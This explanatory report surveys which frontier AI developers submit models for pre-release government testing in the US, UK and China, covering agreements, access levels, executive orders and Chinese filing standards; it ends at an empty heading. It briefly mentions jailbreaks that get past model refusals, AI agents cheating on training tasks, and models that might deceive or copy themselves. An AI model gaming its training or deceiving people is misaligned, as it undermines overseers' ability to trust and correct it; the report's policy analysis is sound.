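# Uneven developer participation in government frontier AI testing

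## How governments test AI models, and why it matters who takes part

State institutes test frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge useful for making biological and chemical weapons. The United States and Britain each run an institute for this work, and both institutes try to test models before the public can use them (pre-release testing), which requires the developer's agreement. Only some developers agree, so the institutes see some frontier models early and the rest only once they are on sale or free to download. Testing at that later point (post-release evaluation) requires no one's agreement, but how much a tester can learn depends heavily on how the developer released the model.

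### The two institutes

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration established it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it took a third name, which is also the title of NIST's official page on its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its best-known published tests came out under the name CAISI, which is still the more convenient name.

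Those duties, as NIST lists them, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of AI systems from "adversary" countries and check them for backdoors or other covert behaviour. Its tests of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek in September 2025, are part of this work. Lutnick presented the 2025 renaming as a break with regulation, but the core of the work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 the centre still had no permanent basis in law. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*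 (2026).

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and took its current name in February 2025. It works on the same cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and on others such as chatbots' ability to persuade people. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but takes that count from the annual report of the institute's parent department.

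### No power to compel

At the beginning of December 2026, neither institute could order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, though politicians in both countries had proposed changing this over the previous year.

In the United States, the closest thing to a requirement is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard for cyber capability and decides which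 models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement for lacking any outside check. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

A compulsory scheme exists only as a bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests, for 30 days before release, and that the NSA could extend this period by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.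 The NSA, rather than CAISI, would have the power to demand access. The administration has instead pursued a voluntary accord on AI. At a meeting on 3 December, it agreed with signatory companies on dates by which they would form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Britain is in a similar position. UK AISI is not a regulator, and in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to hold enforcement powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham went less far at the end of November. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10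 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

British testers' access to new models may depend on the US government as well as the developer. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, news reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had finished its own review. The same month, UK AISI published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

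### One test, from agreement to release

A pre-release test starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. According to NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow for work in classified settings. A list of signatories doesn't show whether developers follow through, because a developer can sign and then deliver nothing, or deliver a model too late for anyone to act on the results.

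The developer then gives testers access to a particular model, on terms that vary widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes together with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can inspect all the internal activity and retrain the model. Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone with grey-box access can work out parts of a model's design from next-word probabilities, and a leak of how its protections work would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures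 can deal with most of these risks.

The state of the model's safeguards matters as much as the level of access. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning abusive accounts. If a tester asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns about the refusal but not whether the model knows how to help. A user might still get at any such knowledge with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse). For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Even black-box access to such a version can reveal a good deal about the upper limit of a model's abilities. The tester also needs the version with safeguards in place to find out how well they work.

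The testing that follows is often rushed. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, while the longest testing periods last more than 20 working days. A model may score poorly because it lacks the skill, because it declined to try, or because something in the test broke, and testers with only a few days may not have time to fix the test and run it again. They may then miss a harmful ability, an error known as a false negative. They can also overrate a danger they had no time to check. In the United States, specialists from other agencies may join the testing and give comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

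The institute gives its findings to the developer privately, and the developer decides what to do with them. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The developer also decides whether to release a model, even if the institute disagrees with it about a danger. Companies told the British committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

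### Open and closed, willing and unwilling

The consequences when a developer skips government testing depend on how it releases its models. A model consists largely of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets others use the model only through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly choose open weights. These models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

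Together with the question of cooperation, this gives four cases.

| Developer and model | What a government tester has before release | What it has after release |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, closed | The access the developer grants, often with safeguards reduced | A customer's access, plus whatever the agreement still provides |
| Cooperates, open-weight | The access the developer grants, while the developer can still change the model for everyone | The whole model |
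| Does not cooperate, closed | Nothing | A customer's access |
| Does not cooperate, open-weight | Nothing | The whole model |

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, a testing institute has white-box access from the day of release. It can train away the model's refusals and measure what it can do without them, run the model as often as its own computers allow, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But the weights come without the developer's records of its training data and safety tests, which would help the institute interpret its results and know where to look. Testing after release is also too late to change what the developer has put out. Once people have copied a model widely, nobody can reliably recall it, so the institute can warn users or prepare defences but can't fix the existing copies. If the developer cooperates, a test before release gives it a last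 chance to correct a fault in every copy.

A closed model from an unwilling developer is the hardest to examine. The tester has to work as a customer, with the safeguards switched on, and Charnock and colleagues point out that these can hide how capable the model is. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the tester from gathering enough answers for a statistically sound result. A low score in these conditions is weak evidence of safety. The developer can also change the model between tests or close the account. Unlike with open weights, the developer can still repair a closed model on its own servers after release, but this depends on the willingness of a developer that has already declined to take part in testing.

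### The institute as a controller

Safety engineers use the word controller for the party that observes a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. For example, an operator in charge of a row of chemical tanks reads the gauges, forms a picture of how hot each tank is, and can open or close valves. The tanks heat up or cool down regardless of what she believes. The example has four parts: what the controller observes, its picture of the process, the actions it can take, and the process itself. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when every valve works.

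A testing institute uses its test results and whatever developers choose to disclose to estimate what the leading models can do and how soon others will match them. Its few options are to tell a developer about a flaw, warn the rest of government, or publish its findings. It has to track how all developers build and release frontier models, including those who have never signed an agreement.

When testing is voluntary, developers decide which models a government institute can examine before release. How much the gaps matter depends on the models it can't test. If these resemble the tested models and only reach the same capabilities some months later, the institute can infer their risks fairly well from the tests it has run. But if developers tend to withhold their riskier models, the institute's picture will be wrong where the danger is greatest, and testing the other models more closely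 won't correct it. A refusal also limits the institute's ability to act, because its most direct action, private advice before release, works only with developers that have given it access. Testing a model after release recovers some of the missing information, but by then the model is already in use.

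## Official records of which developers submit models before release

The US government has announced agreements on pre-release testing with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The public record contains little else about testing of Microsoft's and xAI's models. Official documents rarely name the models that testers received and almost never give the dates they received them. Details of the better-documented cases come from the institutes' own test reports, system cards (documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it), and letters and news reports about disputes.

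### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to their major new models before and after release. It then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with UK AISI, and the two institutes published their findings in November and December 2024. These reports are still among the clearest public evidence of pre-release testing because they name the model, describe the tasks and state that the testing took place before release. Anthropic mentioned the Sonnet test when it launched the model in October 2024, about four weeks before the institutes published their findings.

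The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported in May 2026. According to NIST, the new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Anthropic's agreement remained in place despite the company's dispute with other parts of the government. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

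NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta, which had released its closed flagship model, Muse Spark, four weeks earlier, was not among the signatories, and neither were Amazon and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the announcement when it took it to mean that every major American frontier lab now participated in pre-release evaluation. Signing also shows only that a company is willing in principle to take part.

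The same announcement gives CAISI's total as more than 40 evaluations. This total may include assessments of models already on the market, because NIST's wording does not limit it to pre-release tests. CAISI needs no agreement for those assessments, and it has carried out several on Chinese models. NIST does not name the models or break the total down by developer or year, but it adds that some of the advanced models CAISI evaluated were still unreleased in May.

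The official record has since become thinner. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters noted in June that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Since April, the administration had fired one director of the centre within days and a second had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to stand in. Officials at the centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

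### The British record

UK AISI depends on relationships it has built with developers one at a time. The British government has signed public memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025), but these are broad and non-binding, cover safety testing as one subject among several, and do not commit a company to submitting any particular model.

The institute's tests are easier to document than its agreements. Besides the two joint tests of 2024, it had early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Google said in November 2025 that it had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In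 the same letter he acknowledged that Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1. The AI minister later said that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that statement does not establish whether testing began before Google's first customers had the model.

De Zoete also wrote that the institute tests a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", which suggests that it does not try to test every model. A small institute has good reason to focus on the models most likely to show something new, and it may never have asked to test models from developers that trail the leaders. Some gaps in the British record are therefore probably due to the institute's choices rather than the developers'.

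### Promises and deliveries

Two disputes from 2025 show that a company can make public promises about safety without giving testers its model. Both stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Google, xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. A company could therefore keep this promise by stating that no government had tested its model.

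Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short model card (a brief form of system card) about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI.

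That reply does not give the date the institute received the model. Press reports at the time suggested that it was after the March launch. If so, the institute evaluated the model after release, and nothing it found could have affected the version people were already using. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a release. Google labelled the March version experimental and declared the model generally available only in June, so a test in April or May would have come after the launch but before general availability. For anyone worried about misuse, the March date is the relevant one because the public could use the model from then on.

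Google gave early access to Gemini 3 Pro eight months later, which shows that a developer's participation can change from one model to the next. Classifying Google, or any other company, as simply participating or not participating therefore makes little sense.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly for this. The company published one in August. There is no public record of a government test of Grok 4 before its launch. xAI did not break an agreement with CAISI, because NIST announced none with the company until ten months later. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments more than a year before the launch, and for several weeks it did not publish even the basic account of its own testing that other developers normally provide on the day. Since xAI signed with CAISI, neither party has publicly named an xAI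 model that the centre tested before release.

### The record by developer

The table below lists the main Western developers. "No public record" means that nothing turned up in announcements, institute reports, system cards or press coverage. The fifth column gives a recent, well-documented case for each developer, and there may be later, undisclosed ones.

| Developer | Signed with the US | Tested by the US before release | Tested by the UK before release | Recent model with documented early access | Open or closed |
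|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes (o1) | Yes (o1, GPT-6 Astra) | GPT-6 Astra (UK, 2026) | Mainly closed |
| Anthropic | Yes, August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded) | Yes, but not Mythos 5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (UK, 2025) | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, May 2026 | Early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber; no published test | Early access to Gemini 3 Pro; timing disputed for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 Flash Cyber (US, July 2026) | Gemini closed, Gemma open-weight |
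| Microsoft | Yes, May 2026 | No public record of a named model | No public record | No public record | Both |
| xAI | Yes, May 2026 | No public record of a named model | No public record | No public record | Mainly closed |
| Meta | No public record; the White House was pressing it in June 2026 | No public record | No public record | No public record | Muse Spark closed, Muse Glimmer open-weight |
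| Amazon | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record | Mainly closed |
| Nvidia | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record | Mainly open-weight |
| Mistral | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record | Both |
| Cohere | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record | Both |

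The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no test took place. CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings, and the institutes share their findings with developers privately. NIST's total includes advanced models whose names it has never published. Because CAISI no longer publishes research, outsiders depend even more on what developers choose to disclose. A developer may see no benefit in telling customers that a government tested whether its product could help with weapons.

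What a missing record suggests depends on the company. The evidence is clearest for Meta. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* on 24 June 2026 that the White House was urging Meta to join the voluntary review, to which OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models. The government is unlikely to have pressed Meta publicly if the company had already signed privately, so Meta had probably not signed when it released Muse Spark in April, though it may have signed since. Nobody has reported similar pressure on Amazon, so its empty row could reflect a refusal, a confidential arrangement or a lack of government interest. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian, so it is also possible that neither the UK nor the US government has asked them. The table excludes Chinese developers because they face a different testing regime at home.

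### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements are one of two American routes to early access. When NIST announced the May agreements, it described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a second route led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These three must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

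A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches a set threshold on classified cyber benchmarks. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government can have it for up to 30 days before trusted partners do. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, are meant to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything comparable.

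The 30 days are a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model two days before its partners received it. The period ends at the release to partners, although several news reports say it ends at the public release. If partners receive a model some weeks before the public, the government sees it earlier than those reports suggest. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness, and the president signed the shorter version in private on 2 June.

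The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could give real help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and could be tested early only through CAISI's agreements. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also can't tell whether a developer that submitted nothing declined to take part or had no model that qualified, which makes the empty rows in the table even harder to interpret.

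### A framework that only participants can read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said that it had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies at staff-level meetings. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios called the framework recently completed, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the companies were reviewing a current draft.

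The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. In October the Federation of American Scientists complained that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners. It proposed that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners and that independent research centres, which already work under contract for the defence and security agencies, check the assessments. No public version had been found by the beginning of December.

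There is no official list of participants either. Forlini's sources placed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the August meeting, along with some smaller companies. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report, adds Google. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, names the same six companies as participants in the process. But attending a briefing is even weaker evidence of submitting models than signing an agreement is. Meta and Nvidia heard what the government wanted, but there is no public evidence that either then submitted a model.

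Meta and Nvidia may not have been able to submit some of their models. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the administration would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August, six days after the meeting. If the Reuters account is right, we can't judge either company's willingness to cooperate from the absence of Muse Glimmer or Nvidia's Nemotron models from this process.

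The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. Early testing matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall published weights. The government can study the weights after release, but by then so can everyone else, including the attackers the trusted partners were supposed to get a head start on. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements mentions no similar exception, so Google and Microsoft may still be able to submit their open-weight models for early testing under those agreements. Meta and Nvidia have no such announced agreement.

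Some early reviews took place without the framework. According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Neither case has a published test report, and it is unclear which agency did the work. In June, by contrast, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. The order rules out any licensing requirement, but developers know that the government has other powers and has recently used them, so later submissions may be less voluntary than the official documents suggest.

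### Washington first, London second

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. Koopman (2026) covered the request in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, published in the London newspaper City AM on 25 September. According to Mint's account of the Politico report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners abroad received them.

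A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government played down the likely effect and said its institute continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington.

The accounts disagree about how new this was. Bloomberg called it a change of policy, but the American official told Politico that the administration had done the same with every new frontier model. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with both accounts, because American agencies could have finished testing the model first and still left the British time to test it before release.

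Testing periods are often already short. If American agencies took most of the time a developer had set aside for outside testing, British staff would have to choose between a hurried test before release and one after it. Developers could avoid this by finishing their models earlier or postponing the launch, but both cost money in a competitive market.

Anthropic's case shows how hard it has become to interpret a gap in the British record. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the company had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, though Mint and Bloomberg name only Mythos 5.1. "Declined" may also be the wrong word for a company following a request from its own government, especially soon after it had dealt with export controls on its models. Until then, the lack of a British test for a leading American model could usually be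 attributed to the developer's choice or the institute's priorities. It can now also result from a decision in Washington, and the public record may not show which of these was the reason.

### Pledges about private auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that covers the companies' own controls and the private auditors who will check them, and is not a testing agreement. The signatories who met officials on 3 December were SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA, their internal monitoring teams and outside auditors are due to be in place by 31 December. By then the companies are also to announce a process for internal controls, partly to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent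 committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

None of these milestones gives CAISI or any other agency access to a model. The company hires the auditor, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies follow through. The article also notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. A private auditor may still be useful, particularly for studying how a model behaves inside the company before release, which government testers with a few days' access would have trouble observing. But it is unlikely to have the classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that specialists from the security agencies can bring.

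A second pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", followed in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models. This is the closest Mistral and Cohere have come to a public commitment on outside testing since Seoul, but the pledge does not promise early access to any government institute, and it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce it. The American government, Google and Meta had not signed.

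The lists of signatories only partly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with CAISI, attended the framework meeting and signed both pledges. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord at the December meeting. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced agreement with CAISI, so the accord is not a reliable list of developers that submit models for government testing.

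## What testing Chinese developers undergo before release

Chinese developers must pass a government check before they can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, which is more than the US or UK government requires of its own companies. But the check mainly covers what a model says, especially about politics, and barely covers whether it could help someone break into a computer or make a weapon. Developers decide for themselves whether to test for those dangers. In August 2026, Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks to run such tests.

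### The compulsory filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase from older internet rules that covers services that could shape or spread opinion. A general-purpose chatbot therefore has to file. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

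The provider first assesses the service itself or hires someone to do it, then sends the report to the CAC's office in its province. It also submits its list of blocked keywords, test questions, data-labeling instructions, and user agreement. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it on to the national regulator, which makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on another firm's filed model can go through a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. The regulator publishes their names but not their test results.

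The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. This government testing takes place before release, and the CAC, unlike CAISI or UK AISI, can keep a service off the market.

### What the tests measure

The pass marks come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and takes largely the same approach. The table gives the main figures from the 2024 document.

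| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords or software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
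| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism and promoting terrorism, violence or obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs such as the theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The questions a model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

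TC260-003 addresses dangerous capabilities only in a general instruction. It tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of their models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks. Its existing pass marks would also be too lenient for them, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate remarks, but not for working instructions for a weapon. The tests also assess only answers, so they can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of knowledge.

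The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body under the industry ministry, found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, reported the finding. CAICT has also gone beyond the filing rules by assessing the security of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

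### Publishing weights alone

The 2023 measures regulate services and contain no provisions on publishing weights. On a plain reading, a developer that only published a model's weights would not have to file, but a company that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would. This rarely matters for the best-known developers, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all run services for the Chinese public and have to deal with the regulator anyway.

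A filing for a service does not mean the government has checked each new set of weights. Under TC260-003, providers should repeat the security assessment after important updates, but they can do this themselves. Developers now update their models every few months, so the last government review may well have covered an older and weaker model than the one they publish. The version that outsiders download also lacks the keyword lists and other filters that helped the service pass.

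Beijing has other ways to stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 that officials saw no unacceptable risk in any of them. The inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether officials tested the models for dangerous capabilities or simply weighed the benefits of letting them spread. Open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and improved the country's reputation with developers abroad, which gives officials a reason to be lenient.

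The policy may be changing. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce a system that treats open-weight models differently according to their risk. In autumn 2026, China also announced new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said in October that these would not end open-weight releases.

### How Chinese officials describe the risks

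Official Chinese documents increasingly discuss the dangers that CAISI and UK AISI test for. TC260 led the work on the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a "toolbox" rather than hard law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says the second version, published a year later, showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about people losing control of AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The state newspaper China Daily reported that he said the framework should also protect humanity's long-term survival.

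Concordia AI reported that a third version appeared in September 2026, and that the regulator also drew attention that month to loss of control and to AI's use in biology. President Xi Jinping had mentioned loss of control over AI in a public speech in July. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, found this new and interesting but were not sure he meant the same thing as AI safety researchers abroad, who worry about systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

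Legislation has moved more slowly. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article in which the government promises to support AI research and improve risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, according to AI Safety in China. The article doesn't require developers to pass any new test. Officials seem genuinely concerned about dangerous capabilities, but they have mostly responded with guidance.

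China has no close equivalent of UK AISI. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network, as its Chinese name indicates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation that China was promoting to take over as the main body for the country's AI safety work. Foreign institutes looking for a Chinese partner that tests unreleased models would therefore have trouble deciding which organisation to contact.

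### Voluntary promises and published tests

Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign.

More Chinese developers made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had organised with CAICT's help. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. The written commitments resemble those of Western companies, but they set no thresholds at which a developer should hold a model back and give no government institute the right to test one.

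What the companies have published about their own tests varies a great deal:

- DeepSeek included safety tests in its paper on the R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it had released the model. It rated the model on its own as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer behind the company's filters. It also warned that people could remove the protections of a public model with further training.
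- Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes automated red-teaming. The company checked whether the model refused harmful and criminal requests, including requests disguised in code or spread over several turns of conversation.
- Alibaba published Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a set of models that sort prompts and answers into safe, unsafe and controversial. Other developers can use them as filters.
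- Z.ai's model card for its August 2026 model, *GLM-5.3*, gives detailed scores for hacking skills but no results from safety tests.

The first three mainly cover refusals and filters, which matter much less once somebody has the weights and can retrain the model. Z.ai's card is closer to what a government tester would want to know, although the company presents the scores as selling points. The examples from 2025 are several model generations old. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from cheating on their training tasks and Moonshot's limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks, so both companies have evidently continued working on safety.

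### GLM-5.3

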